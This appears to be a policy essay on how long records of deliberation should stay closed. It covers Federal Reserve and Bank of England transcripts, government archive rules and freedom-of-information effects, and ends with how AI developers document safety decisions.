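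The prospect of being judged later may still influence behavior. The changes that researchers found after 1993 suggest that members cared how they would look to people who read the transcripts too late to punish them. But such late judgment gives the public no say over who runs the Fed. A chair's term lasts four years, so with a five-year lag the Senate always votes on a second term before any transcript from the first is public. With a three-year lag and the same yearly releases, the 2008 transcripts would have come out in early 2012, still too late for the vote on Bernanke's second term but well before the vote on Yellen.

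## Policymakers' testimony and the choice of what to record

A transcript doesn't show what officials kept to themselves in a meeting. Only the officials know that, and several have described how publication affected them. Most agree that publication made the Fed's meetings stiffer, but they disagree about how much this mattered and whether the remedy is to record less.

### How far to trust the insiders

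Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey, a political scientist, analyzed the transcripts by computer and interviewed 22 people who had taken part in Fed meetings or in congressional hearings about the Fed. In her 2013 book, *Deliberating American Monetary Policy*, she concluded that members came to rely more on set-piece speeches. Warsh (2014), in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, quotes her view that publication "quite possibly contributed" to this change, perhaps by driving the real argument into unrecorded pre-meetings. But the timing of the change did not closely match the 1993 decision, and she thought it had other causes too.

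Donald Kohn was on the Fed's staff when the transcripts came to light, took part in the first discussions about what to do with them, and later sat on the committee. "Did it impede discussion? Yes, to some extent," he said in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate, Warsh says in book*. He added that members prepared better once they relied more on written statements. Because Kohn helped work out the release policy, his admission that it did some harm carries more weight than a critic's claim would. His point about preparation is also consistent with the greater use of figures that Hansen and colleagues measured.

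Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in May 2026, is the best-known critic of the transcripts. He told an interviewer in 2023 that policymakers "do not want to appear wrong with the benefit of hindsight" and so hedge when they know that the Fed will publish a recording. Warsh joined the committee in 2006, more than twelve years after members learned that outsiders would read their words, so he can describe from experience how guarded his colleagues were, but not whether members had been less guarded before. Some of his colleagues risked appearing wrong anyway, as James Bullard did in August 2008 when he played down the danger to the financial system.

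Warsh's own account also gives reasons to doubt that the recorder was the main problem. He wrote in 2014 that members deferred more to the chair in the later period, and that a chair's manner can encourage discussion or crowd it out. He had seen nobody avoid the transcripts as such. Members talked in corridors in twos and threes because 19 participants and about 60 staff made the formal meeting too large for much of the discussion. If he is right, much of that conversation would stay in the corridors even with the recorder off. Kohn says recent chairs have sounded out their colleagues before each meeting, which "takes away spontaneity too".

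This testimony is useful for identifying causes, but it can't show how large an effect any of them had. Former officials are recalling meetings from years ago, and most would have had an easier time if fewer people could read the records.

### Two days, two rules

In March 2014, the Bank of England faced scrutiny similar to the Gonzalez hearings. It confirmed to a parliamentary committee that it had long recorded the meetings of its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets British interest rates, and erased each recording after publishing the minutes. Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, asked Warsh to advise on whether to publish transcripts. Warsh listened to recordings and interviewed all the current members and those who had served since 2007.

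The MPC met over two days each month. On the first day its nine members worked through the economic news from a short agenda, and on the second each explained how he or she would vote. Warsh applied to the two days a distinction between inquiry and advocacy that David Garvin and Michael Roberto, two writers on management, had drawn in 2001. In inquiry, people share information freely, test their assumptions and consider one another's doubts, while in advocacy they pick the facts that support a position they already hold. Warsh heard mostly inquiry on the first day and mostly advocacy on the second.

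He therefore recommended a different rule for each day. The Bank should stop recording the first day, because members who expected publication might lose what he called a "safe space" for argument. It should transcribe the second day and publish the transcript after five to ten years. By the second day, he reasoned, members have nearly finished deliberating and are mainly setting out their reasons, so publication would do less harm. It might also make them prepare better, although he had found no lack of preparation.

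Warsh wanted the minutes to keep the first day visible by explaining what members had argued about, which explanations they had considered and how much weight they gave each. He also wanted the Bank to publish the staff's briefing papers with the second-day transcript, and to announce each decision immediately, with the reasons and individual votes. This is layered release without a transcript of the first day. He justified the timetable by the purpose of each record. Markets need an explanation immediately, the public can judge a decision only after some years, and historians can wait longer still.

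The recordings Warsh admired are weak evidence for not recording, because members argued freely on the first day while the Bank was taping them. If they knew about the tapes, recording alone did not silence them, presumably because they trusted the Bank to erase the tapes. Policymakers may well speak less freely when they expect publication, as Greenspan had warned in 1993. But if publication was the problem, the Bank could have protected its members by keeping the recording closed for much longer.

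Warsh advised against transcripts for two of the Bank's other bodies. One supervised individual banks and insurers and worked mainly with their confidential data. The other, the Financial Policy Committee, looked for unlikely events that could badly damage the financial system. If its members did their jobs well, he pointed out, their worst fears would probably never come true, and a transcript might confuse readers instead of helping them hold anyone to account. He suggested revisiting the question in three to five years.

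His point about the Financial Policy Committee limits the case for delay more generally. Prat argues for waiting because outsiders can judge advice better once they see its results, but a prevented disaster never becomes visible, however long the delay. People who decide whether an AI model is safe to release face the same difficulty. Later readers can still judge whether the warnings were reasonable given what the group knew, but to do so they need the evidence and the objections as well as the outcome.

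### Why five to ten years

Warsh admitted that nobody can calculate the right lag precisely. He judged it by the length of economic cycles, how long members serve and the practice of other central banks.

Economic cycles matter to the timing of release because members should be free to change their minds. If the Bank published transcripts while it was still raising rates, Warsh argued, members might cling to what they had said at the start. The average British business cycle since 1955 had lasted about six years, with just under three and a half years of growth and almost two and a half of decline. Financial cycles, the longer swings in credit and asset prices, had averaged about thirteen years since 1880. Warsh thought the Bank should give some weight to the length of a financial cycle but need not wait for a whole one.

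The argument about changing one's mind supports only the lower part of his range. A lag of six years would outlast the average business cycle, and even a lag of four would outlast the average upswing. A lag also spares a member from public reminders of an old opinion during the cycle, but the transcript will still show the change of mind when it comes out.

Warsh found that members had served about five years on average and that 40% had served five years or more. With a lag of five to ten years, he wrote, many would still answer for their words, because they remained in public service or still cared about their reputations. The longer the lag, the more accountability depends on reputation rather than continued service.

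### Eight years in practice

The Bank of England (2014) accepted Warsh's recommendations on the day it published his review and chose an eight-year lag, which it said would "strike the right balance" between a safe space and accountability. The rule applied from the March 2015 meeting. The Bank published the first transcripts in January 2024, nearly nine years after the earliest meeting they covered.

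The Bank went further than Warsh had asked in one respect. Starting in August 2015, it planned to publish the minutes with the decision instead of two weeks later. British investors would get an account of the discussion immediately, while American investors wait three weeks for theirs.

An eight-year delay in publication is long enough to end most accountability in office. Under the rules Warsh described, the MPC's outside members serve for at most six years, so they leave before the Bank publishes anything they said. The governor serves a single eight-year term and would be leaving just as the first transcripts became due. Only a deputy governor, who can serve for ten years, might still be in the same post, and only for transcripts from the first two years. Parliament could question a former member who had moved to another public job, but only historians and professional peers would judge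 the others.

Researchers will find it harder to judge the effect of this reform than the effect of the Fed's. The Bank erased its old recordings, so nobody can compare the earlier debates with the later ones. Researchers also can't check whether the first day became livelier after 2015, because the Bank stopped recording it. They still have the minutes, but the Bank changed how it prepared them in the same year.

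The Bank's package also showed that a lag can be shortened after people have spoken. Until 2013, the minutes of its board of directors, known as the Court, stayed closed for 100 years. Directors who met during the financial crisis of 2007–09 could reasonably have expected that nobody then alive would read the record. In 2014 the Bank announced that it would release the crisis minutes the following month, with some deletions, because a parliamentary committee had asked for them. It also cut the wait for the Court's other old minutes, eventually to 20 years. The public gained a good deal from this, but anyone deciding how frankly to speak under a long lag would have noticed that the Bank had shortened one.

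### Longer waits in Japan and the euro area

Warsh surveyed other central banks in 2014 and found that only two in the advanced economies, the Fed and the Bank of Japan, published transcripts. The table shows the rules as he found them, with the Bank of England's reform added.

| Central bank | Fullest record it releases | Lag | Earlier account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Transcript of the whole meeting | 5 years | Minutes |
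| Bank of England | Transcript of the decision meeting | 8 years | Fuller minutes |
| Bank of Japan | Transcript | 10 years | Minutes |
| European Central Bank | Internal minutes | 30 years | Published accounts, from 2015 |

The European Central Bank (ECB) relies most heavily on the early summary. It had kept its minutes for internal use, to be opened as historical records after 30 years. In 2014 it was preparing to publish an account of each meeting. After 30 years hardly anyone who spoke will still be in office, so the full record is useful to historians but does little for accountability.

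The ECB may have a better reason than the others for such a long wait. Its governing council includes the heads of the national central banks, who could face pressure at home for a vote that suited the euro area as a whole. Iaryczower and colleagues found a mild form of this problem among the Fed's regional presidents. A 30-year lag would weaken that pressure much more than a five-year lag.

Nobody has shown that one of these lags works better than another. The banks differ in size, in how members vote and in whom they answer to, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of the lag from everything else.

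### The Fed's dispute in 2026

In a 2023 interview with Simon Bowmaker of New York University, for a book due in 2027, Warsh applied his British idea to the Fed. He said it should record and publish only the final "decision round of discussions". He wanted members to have a "family fight" beforehand and to argue a 60–40 view as if they were 95% sure of it, so that everyone heard the best case for each side. He said the decision round should stay on the record because it shows what each member believes and why.

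Warsh announced five task forces on June 17, at his first press conference as chair (Derby, 2026, *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations*). One is reviewing communications, including transcripts (American Banker, *'We have a task force for that'*). The Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026) names the group's three leaders: Peter Fisher of the University of Washington; Arminio Fraga, a former head of Brazil's central bank; and Mervyn King, who was governor of the Bank of England until the year before Warsh's review of the Bank. The task forces report to the FOMC, which will make the decision. Warsh expected most of them to finish by the end of 2026. As of early December, the communications group appears to have published no proposal on transcripts.

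Sarah Binder, a political scientist who has written a history of the Fed's relations with Congress, told Reuters that "suspicions grow" once people learn that the Fed is turning off its tape recorder, and that they start to wonder how the committee really reached its decision. Reuters noted that President Trump was seeking more influence over the Fed at the time. People might therefore suspect that an unrecorded discussion concealed political pressure.

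Her warning also explains why the British precedent is weaker than it looks. The Bank of England had never published a transcript, so the public gained information when the Bank stopped recording one day of its meetings and began transcribing the other. The same rule at the Fed would give the public less than it gets now, because the Fed has published the whole discussion for more than 30 years.

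Robert Hetzel, formerly of the Richmond Fed, argues instead for earlier release. In *Reforming the Federal Reserve*, Hetzel (2026) calls the five-year wait for transcripts "excessive secrecy" and suggests releasing them after perhaps three months. He thinks the committee should commit to a consistent rule for setting rates and defend it in public, because otherwise a chair can blame every recession or bout of inflation on an outside shock. Koroes reports that Hetzel repeated the call in October and extended it to the Tealbook, the staff's book of forecasts and policy options.

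Hetzel can point out that the Fed has sped up almost everything else. Todd observes that the committee's public statements have become much fuller since 1995 and that the Fed has added press conferences, while the transcripts still follow the original schedule. But fuller statements can also make early transcripts less necessary, since the public already knows more about the decision.

Other former officials worry less about transcripts than about the Fed becoming less open in general. Thomas Hoenig, a former president of the Kansas City Fed, expected the review to produce "a much more limited communications framework", according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh's task forces are set to transform the Fed*. In American Banker's *Talk less, smile more*, Kohn agrees with Warsh that the Fed can lock itself into its plans by saying too much about them, but insists that the public needs to know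 why the committee acts as it does. Alan Blinder, who presented the five-year rule to the committee in 1995, said he would hate to see a return to the "bad old days" of secrecy.

### What an unrecorded first round would lose

If the Fed under Greenspan had recorded only the policy round, it would have kept about a fifth of the words spoken at its meetings and lost the economic round, where members explained what they thought was happening and why. Historians use that material. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes and colleagues went through the discussions from 1966 to 1990 by hand and recorded each participant's preferred policy and stated reasons. They found that members disagreed partly because they had different beliefs about how interest rates work. Those who thought rates mainly affect output tended to cite output when they wanted a cut, while those who thought rates mainly affect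 prices talked more about inflation. A researcher with only the final statements would see the preferences and some of the reasons, but would have much less evidence of the beliefs behind them.

The best-known passages in the transcripts might also have gone unrecorded. The 1996 exchange on price stability was not about that month's interest rate, and David Stockton's reassurance in September 2008 came with the staff forecast. Warsh's British plan would have preserved the forecast document, but not a record of what members asked or failed to ask about it.

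Members are having an argument of this kind now. According to Newsquawk's (2026) summary of the June 2026 minutes, many participants expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up the prices of technology and electricity. Some thought that AI would eventually lower inflation by making firms more productive. Whether the Fed should cut rates may depend on who is right. Under the present rule, readers will learn in early 2032 who held each view and on what evidence. If the Fed had already stopped recording the first round, readers would know only that "many" participants held one view and "some" held the other.

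Warsh argued in 2014 that better minutes could convey the substance of an unrecorded debate. The Fed's experience is not encouraging, since its minutes left out the 1996 agreement on 2% inflation and understated members' pessimism when rates were falling. Kohn adds that the staff use the recordings to write the minutes, so ending the recordings could make the minutes worse when readers would depend on them more. Warsh had suggested hiring more note-takers if necessary.

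He had also presented his British proposals as a package, in which the Bank would give up one record and improve several others. So far the Fed has been cutting back its other disclosures. The committee's statement in June 2026 ran to about 130 words, down from the usual 300 to 400, and Warsh declined to submit his own economic projections. The task force may yet recommend fuller minutes or earlier release of staff papers. Without such improvements, the Fed would be copying only the restrictive part of the British reform.

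Moving the British rule to the Fed would also end publication where it seems to have done the most good. Hansen and colleagues found the clearest signs of better preparation in the economic round, which the Fed would no longer record. The Fed would still record the policy round, where the study found the clearest signs of caution and publication seems to have done the most harm.

This objection is strong but not conclusive. Members already prepared their economic remarks before 1993, so that round had little spontaneity to lose. Warsh hopes for the kind of loose argument he heard in London, which the Fed did not have even then. But the MPC had about 15 people in the room and the FOMC has about 80, so members who are afraid of looking foolish would still have a large audience, and anyone in it could talk about the meeting afterward. Warsh cautioned in 2014 against assuming that what happened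 at the Fed would happen at the Bank of England, and the same caution applies to assuming that what happened at the Bank would happen at the Fed.

His plan has one advantage over the present arrangement, which leaves the governors to settle matters without the regional presidents. An unrecorded first round would let all 19 participants argue together. However, the model by Swank and colleagues predicts that the recorded meeting would then become a formality. The decision might be better informed, but readers would learn very little from the transcript.

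Hetzel's plan would continue to record meetings, but the record might still lose the same reasoning. Its three-month lag is close to the two months that Gonzalez proposed in 1993, so Greenspan's warning applies almost directly. Members would also see their remarks published during the same cycle of rate changes, when Warsh expects people to cling to old positions. If they responded by settling more in private, historians would get a complete record of a less informative meeting. Hetzel's plan would still give Congress a chance to question officials about their reasoning before they leave office, which neither Warsh's plan nor the present rule provides.

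Some of that reasoning could be published early without a transcript. The economics blog Money and Banking proposes that the Fed link each participant's expected path for interest rates to the forecasts behind it. Readers could then see whether two participants disagreed about the economy or about how to respond to it, although they would not see how either answered an objection.

Binder's concern about suspicion supports keeping a record even if nobody may read it for a long time. The Fed could show that its old transcripts contained no scandal by releasing them in 1994, but it could never answer an accusation about an unrecorded discussion that way. A release after five years comes too late to calm suspicion about this month's decision, but officials who know a record exists have a reason not to mislead the public about what they said.

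The Fed could therefore record the first round and keep it closed for longer than the second, perhaps for the 20 years that Britain applies to most government papers. Speakers would have much less to fear than under a five-year lag, and historians would eventually be able to read the discussion. But Congress or a court might force the record open early, as the Fed found in 1993. Only an unrecorded meeting avoids that risk, and nobody could ever recover what was said there, including later committee members who wanted to know why their predecessors acted as they did.

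## Cabinet papers, presidential advice and the unwritten record

Britain, Australia and the United States set by law how long government papers are withheld, in most cases for decades. The rules cover the papers that ministers read before a meeting and the advice that officials sent them, as well as what people said in the meeting. People who don't want their words read later can therefore avoid writing them down, an option that a speaker in front of a tape recorder doesn't have.

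### How long governments keep papers closed

| Records | Usual lag | Who can keep them closed for longer |
|---|---|---|
| British government records | Up to 20 years | A secretary of state, with advice from an outside council |
| Australian government records | 20 years | National Archives staff, who check each record on request |
| Australian cabinet notebooks | 30 years | National Archives staff, in the same way |
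| New Zealand cabinet papers and minutes | 30 business days after the final decision | Ministers |
| Confidential advice to a US president | Up to 12 years after the president leaves office | Nobody under the Presidential Records Act, though a president may claim executive privilege |
| Deliberations within US agencies | Up to 25 years | The agency, if another exemption applies |

Harold Wilson's government cut the wait for most British government records from 50 years to 30 in the late 1960s. In 2007 Prime Minister Gordon Brown asked the newspaper editor Paul Dacre to review the rule with a historian and a retired senior official. The three reviewers called the rule "anachronistic and unsustainable" and proposed 15 years instead, according to Panopticon's *Proposal to Halve Thirty Year Rule* (2009).

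The government chose 20 years. The Ministry of Justice's *Government Response to the 30-Year Rule Review* (2010) explains that ministers' careers rarely last more than 15 years, while civil servants' careers often do. The government did not want either group to be reopening old disputes while still in office. It also wanted ministers to be able to consider every option in confidence, and feared that people would stop recording ideas properly if records were released too soon. It had practical reasons too: departments held at least two million paper files between 20 and 30 years old, and reviewers need some distance from events to judge which files matter.

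Pemberton (2008), a historian who gave evidence to Dacre, had already questioned the argument about careers. *30 Year Rule Review* pointed out that many senior civil servants had joined before 1978, so anyone could already read their early advice under the 30-year rule. Only a delay as long as a whole working life would prevent this, and a shorter delay just means that it happens to more officials. Pemberton was more worried that departments without enough trained staff would destroy files they would otherwise have kept.

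Parliament passed the 20-year rule in 2010, and the government applied it to papers written when the wait was 30 years. It considered this fair because, since 2005, anyone could already request these papers under the Freedom of Information Act. Twenty years is therefore the longest normal wait, and a requester may get a paper much sooner. After 20 years, officials can no longer withhold a paper on the grounds that it shows how ministers formed a policy, but they can withhold commercially sensitive material for 30 years.

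A department that has not reviewed and transferred its records after 20 years needs a secretary of state's approval to keep them. The National Archives says an advisory council examines these requests "with particular care". The safeguard depends on departments reviewing and transferring their records on time. The National Archives' *Public Minutes of the 19 May 2025 Advisory Council Meeting* (2025) mention the Foreign Office's "inability to meet its statutory duties" on public records.

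Australia made a similar cut, reducing the wait for most records from 30 years to 20 over a decade starting in 2011, according to the National Archives of Australia's *Access to records under the Archives Act* (2020). It cut the wait for cabinet notebooks, officials' notes of what ministers say in cabinet, from 50 years to 30. Readers can therefore see most papers ten years before they learn who argued for what. The extra decade presumably protects collective responsibility, the convention that ministers argue in private and then all defend the decision.

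Since January 2019, New Zealand departments have had to publish cabinet papers and minutes within 30 business days of a final decision unless there is good reason not to, under the Cabinet Office's *Proactive Release of Cabinet Material* (2023). The government that introduced the rule said it would make decisions easier to understand and strengthen the accountability of "decision makers and advisors" (Scoop's *Government to proactively release Cabinet papers*). The rule protects ministers while they are still deciding. It also affects candor less than its speed suggests, because the minutes record what cabinet decided rather than what each minister said.

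The weakness of New Zealand's rule is that ministers control it. Only they can approve a release, according to the Public Service Commission's *Proactive Release of Official Information*, and approval does not guarantee publication. Wendy McGuinness asked why only 233 of 402 approved papers had been published, in a question reproduced in the Commission's *Official Information Request* (2025).

In the United States, a president's papers were private property until the 1970s. After resigning in 1974, Richard Nixon made an agreement with a federal official that allowed the White House tapes to be destroyed after ten years or on his death, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Presidential Records Act* (2026). Congress stopped this. In 1977 the Supreme Court reasoned that a president should not have to depend on a predecessor's whim for records of decisions that still bind the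 government. In 1978 Congress made the records of all later presidents public property.

Under the 1978 act, a departing president can close certain kinds of record for up to 12 years. One kind is "confidential communications requesting or submitting advice" (U.S. Code, 2019). The 12 years start when the president leaves office, so advice from the first weeks of a two-term presidency can stay closed for 20 years, and advice from the last week for only 12. At least two successors will normally have taken office by the time the 12 years end. The former president can lift the restriction early. The act also closes nearly all the records to the public for the first five years, but this is to give archivists time to process them.

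Federal agencies come under a different law, the US Freedom of Information Act, which lets them withhold documents that show officials deliberating before a decision. In 2016 Congress ended this protection for records at least 25 years old when requested. In 2014 a court had allowed the CIA to withhold a staff historian's draft history of the Bay of Pigs landing, written in the early 1980s. The agency released it after the law changed. The 25-year limit matches the age at which most classified records come up for automatic declassification. It does not affect the other exemptions, so an agency can still withhold an old document to protect national security, for example.

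### Why the Fed stopped writing its memoranda in 1976

Any of these rules could fail if people respond by writing less. The Fed's 1976 decision to end its most detailed official record is an unusually well-documented example of this.

From 1936 the Fed's staff wrote a long, third-person account of every FOMC meeting, attributing views by name. Outsiders saw only brief summaries until 1964, when the chairman, William McChesney Martin, persuaded the committee to open the accounts for 1960 and earlier. His colleagues had suggested lags of three to 25 years, according to Todd. After the Freedom of Information Act took effect in 1967, the committee kept two records. It gave requesters a bare list of its actions and released the long account, renamed the memorandum of discussion, after about five years.

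The committee kept this system until David Merrill, a law student at Georgetown University, challenged it in court. In 1975 he sued for the memoranda of that year's January and February meetings. A district court ordered the Fed to release their "segregable facts", meaning factual passages that make sense without the confidential opinions around them. A subcommittee under Governor Philip Coldwell proposed a new memorandum containing only such facts. Arthur Burns, by then the chairman, worried that without the arguments the committee would appear to consider very little, and that any memorandum would attract more lawsuits. He proposed to stop writing memoranda and publish a fuller summary sooner. Paul Volcker, then president of the New York Fed, could accept this but feared critics would say that "we are hiding more than we are revealing". On May 18, 1976, the committee voted for Burns's plan,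 with only Coldwell against.

The committee said publicly that the benefits of the memoranda "did not justify their relatively high costs". In a private memo a month earlier, quoted in *Reasons for Discontinuing Memorandum of Discussion in 1976* (Bernard 1992), Burns had instead stressed the harm that early disclosure might do and the senior staff time that the court order had taken up. Producing the memoranda cost an estimated $64,000 in 1977, so the ordinary cost of writing them can hardly have been decisive.

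Burns also had a reasonable case that most readers would be better off. In letters to Congress, which the Fed's secretary circulated to the committee (Broida and Burns, 1976), he argued that a summary released after a month was more useful than a narrative released after five years. The summary would also be organized by issue, while readers of the memoranda had to search through remarks in the order people made them. He added that the public had made little use of the memoranda and that only two members of Congress had complained about losing them.

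The summary grew from four or five pages to about 15, and the committee published it after about 30 days instead of 45. But it used phrases such as "a number of members felt" instead of names. The summary of the January 1977 meeting was unusually long, at 31 pages, but still only a quarter as long as the memorandum from a year before. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because later historians most need a full record, and they had two months to object to losing records they would not have expected to see for five years.

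Between 1977 and 1983, members of Congress introduced four bills to bring the memoranda back, with minimum release delays of three or four years. Burns told them three years was too short, but he called the lack of legal protection against earlier release the "most important" problem. Two years later Coldwell, speaking for the Board, accepted three years if the law guaranteed that nobody could get the record sooner. In 1981 Frederick Schultz preferred an average of four and a half years, but said he could not "pound the desk" over a somewhat shorter wait. None of the bills became law. The House passed one in 1979, but it failed in the Senate after an objection from Lawton Chiles, who reportedly wanted to bring the FOMC under the stricter Government in the Sunshine Act.

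Fed officials could therefore accept several different lags, as long as nobody could force an earlier release. They stopped writing the memoranda when a court made the five-year lag uncertain. The Fed won the Merrill case in June 1981, but by then it had written no memoranda for five years. This suggests that, when a body designs a release rule, legal protection for the lag may matter more than an extra year or two of delay.

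The quality of the record fell before it ended. *Release of unofficial memoranda of discussion for early 1976* (Altmann, 1981) reports that the staff gave low priority to the memoranda for the first three meetings of 1976 and finished them only in early 1978. The staff did not ask participants to check them because so much time had passed and the committee had changed so much.

The case is good evidence that a threat of early disclosure can stop people from writing an official record, but not that members spoke less freely. The discussion survived in the rough transcripts that Burns had the staff keep. The oldest is from the meeting of March 29, 1976, where he began to argue for abolishing the memoranda. In December 1992 Normand Bernard, a Fed official, told the committee that "no official record of the discussion exists" for later meetings, which was accurate because the transcripts were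 unofficial.

### What freedom of information did in Britain

Britain's Freedom of Information Act, in force since 2005, let researchers look for the same response across a whole government. Three claims often appear together in this debate: that people say less, write less, and move to channels that are harder to search. Each needs its own evidence, because short minutes, for example, might follow a lively argument that nobody wrote down.

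Robert Hazell, who led research on the Act at University College London's Constitution Unit, similarly divided the chilling effect into less thorough advice from officials, less frank discussion among ministers and a poorer official record. His group interviewed 100 people for its study of central government and another 20 for a project on policymaking, according to the Burns Commission's *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell* (2015). Ministers strongly believed that the Act was having a chilling effect. Officials were less convinced, because they knew that outsiders were unlikely to ask for any particular piece of advice. Hazell found no strong evidence that the Act had caused a chilling effect. Tighter budgets or the move to electronic files could also explain any decline in the records.

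Ben Worthy, who worked with Hazell, goes further in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* (2025), reporting that the Act, if anything, made civil servants take record-keeping more seriously, because they expected a missing record to cause them more trouble than an embarrassing one. He adds that departments have not noticeably increased their use of the two exemptions that protect policy discussions.

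The figures on exemptions are weaker support than the interviews. If officials had stopped writing down sensitive advice, departments would have had less of it to withhold, so steady use of the exemptions is also consistent with a chilling effect. The interviews are limited too, because few officials would volunteer that they avoid making records they ought to keep. But they could easily have blamed the Act for doing so, and most did not.

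Dacre's review noted that records could become less detailed and accurate as demand for early disclosure grew. But it also found that most civil servants had adapted to the Act, and that some thought early scrutiny "concentrates the mandarin mind" and leads to better-argued papers. This resembles the discipline effect at the Fed, although Dacre relied on what people told him rather than on a comparison of documents.

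Two later inquiries were also unable to compare what people said in private with what they would have said without the Act. When the House of Commons Justice Committee reviewed the Act in 2012, former ministers and senior officials told it about a chilling effect, but the committee found the evidence inconclusive and advised against any major reduction in openness. In 2015 the government appointed a commission under Lord Burns, a former head of the Treasury's civil service. It reported on March 1, 2016, that the Act was generally working well. Worthy and Hazell say in *Disruptive or beneficial?* that this finding came as some surprise.

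A dispute over cabinet minutes about the Iraq war may have mattered more than the volume of requests. The information commissioner, who enforces the Act, ordered the government to release the minutes, and Hazell found that some of the officials he interviewed around that time were thinking about the order. Ministers eventually vetoed the release. As in the Merrill case, people who had assumed that a record would stay closed for decades learned that an outside body might open it after a few years.

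Hazell told Lord Burns that in countries where cabinet papers are wholly exempt from disclosure, people have sometimes attached other information to them so that it would be exempt too. A rule that set a longer lag for one type of record than for another would encourage the same behavior.

### Messages that disappear

The evidence about senior politicians is more worrying, and much of it concerns phones. In 2022 the information commissioner reported "extensive use of private correspondence channels" by ministers and staff at Britain's health department, and said the practice was common across much of the government. The report did not find that people used these channels to avoid the Act. Officials and ministers needed a fast way to talk during the Covid pandemic, and they already had WhatsApp on their phones.

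Some people deleted messages or left meetings unrecorded with disclosure in mind. Messages published by the Covid inquiry show Vaughan Gething, later first minister of Wales, telling colleagues that he was deleting a group's messages because "they can be captured in an FOI". Scotland's national clinical director called deletion a "pre-bed ritual" just after somebody in a chat had mentioned freedom of information. In Northern Ireland, an inquiry into a failed green-heating subsidy learned that meetings had gone unrecorded to frustrate freedom of information requests. Worthy, who collected these cases, concludes that there are signs of a chill among senior politicians but not among officials. The Northern Irish case suggests that the line between the two groups is less clear.

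Of the three claims, the move to other channels has the most direct evidence, because investigators have found the messages. It is also the hardest to blame on disclosure rules, since people in offices without such rules use WhatsApp too. A group chat may leave a better record than the corridor conversation it replaced, unless people delete it.

There is solid evidence that some people write less because of disclosure, but not that most do. The Fed's committee and the Northern Irish government cut back their records for this reason, while the civil servants Hazell and Worthy interviewed mostly did not.

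It is hardest to establish whether people also say less, because that requires recordings from before and after a rule change. The Fed has such recordings, and its members questioned one another less after 1993. For the British cabinet, the only evidence is testimony from ministers such as Tony Blair, who said that the Act made people "very cautious" about frank conversations. When people speak less candidly in recorded meetings, they may also be having their frank discussions elsewhere. The Fed's pre-meetings and the Bank of England's unrecorded first day both let people speak freely, but later readers cannot see what was said.

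All this British evidence comes from a law that lets people request a document the day after someone writes it. A guaranteed delay of several years should give people less reason to keep their views out of the record, so delayed release alone would probably have a smaller effect than the British cases suggest.

### Which duties to keep records have worked

A government can respond by requiring people to create records as well as keep them. Dacre recommended an explicit duty in the Civil Service Code to keep "full, accurate and impartial records". The government replied that the code set out values rather than tasks, but promised to consider the idea at the next revision. A separate code of practice already told public bodies to make sure their staff kept adequate records.

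Such duties seem to work best on people who would suffer for breaking them. The officials Worthy interviewed feared getting into trouble over a missing record, and this discouraged them from leaving things unwritten. Ministers have less to fear because no line manager can discipline them for an empty file. After journalists caught Michael Gove, then a minister, using private email for government business, Britain extended its disclosure rules to private accounts. This closed one gap, but the rules can't recover deleted messages.

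It also helps if the people who make the record are not the ones it might embarrass. The Fed's staff, for example, kept transcribing the tapes after FOMC members voted to end the memoranda. Those transcripts survived partly by luck, but they gave the Fed a nearly complete record without relying on any speaker to write things down.

Since 2023, New Zealand has published figures on compliance, with departments required to report every six months how many cabinet papers they release. People can use these reports to ask why approved papers have not been released, as McGuinness did. The reports don't cover advice that officials gave aloud to keep it out of a paper.

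The United States has one of the broadest duties to document decisions. The Presidential Records Act requires presidents to make sure that their "activities, deliberations, decisions, and policies" are adequately documented. Since 2014, whether the law covers a message has depended on its content rather than the device it is on, and White House staff who use a private account for official messages must copy them to a government account within 20 days. The act has been more successful at preserving records than at getting people to create them. It ended the custom of presidents taking their papers home, but "adequately" is a vague standard, and an outsider can rarely prove that a memo should have been written.

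Whether presidential records are preserved at all now depends on the courts. On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department advised the White House that the act was unconstitutional and that the president "need not further comply with its dictates". Historians and other groups sued, and on May 20 a district judge ordered the administration to follow the act while the case continued. At a hearing on October 16, an appeals panel seemed very doubtful of the government's argument, according to Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over ‘sad’ push* (2026). If the government wins, each president could again decide which records to keep, and the 12-year limit would apply only to those.

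## What AI developers record about safety decisions

AI developers own the records of their decisions about whether a model is safe, much as US presidents owned their papers before 1978. No public-records law lets outsiders request them. Whether these records survive depends on what each company has promised to write down and on a few recent laws about keeping documents.

Most of the promises are in developers' published safety frameworks. In a framework, the developer lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that threshold. The decision record consists of the papers, minutes, objections and reasons from three kinds of decision: judging whether a model has reached a threshold, accepting its safeguards as good enough, and changing the framework.

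### Judging a model and its safeguards

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test each new frontier model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which decides whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could cause severe harm, what would prevent each kind of harm, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation to the chief executive, who decides. The board can reverse the decision.

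OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's "decision and reasoning". Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, though access to very sensitive information is limited. For major releases, OpenAI tells the public what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead, but it may redact or summarize this information to protect safety or its intellectual property.

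The promise leaves gaps where later readers would most want detail. The chief executive can overrule the group or act without it, and OpenAI doesn't separately promise to record the reasons for doing so. The group's chair makes its final decisions, so a record of the group's reasoning could leave out other members' objections. OpenAI promises public explanations only for major deployments, so it doesn't have to explain why it shelved a model.

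In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI says it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. Someone reading this record years later could check whether those conditions had arisen, which is a fairer test than asking whether the decision turned out well.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The report covers its public models and some it uses only internally, and explains why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the remaining risks. Staff draft the report and ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve it. They then send the report, their decision and the internal feedback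 to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

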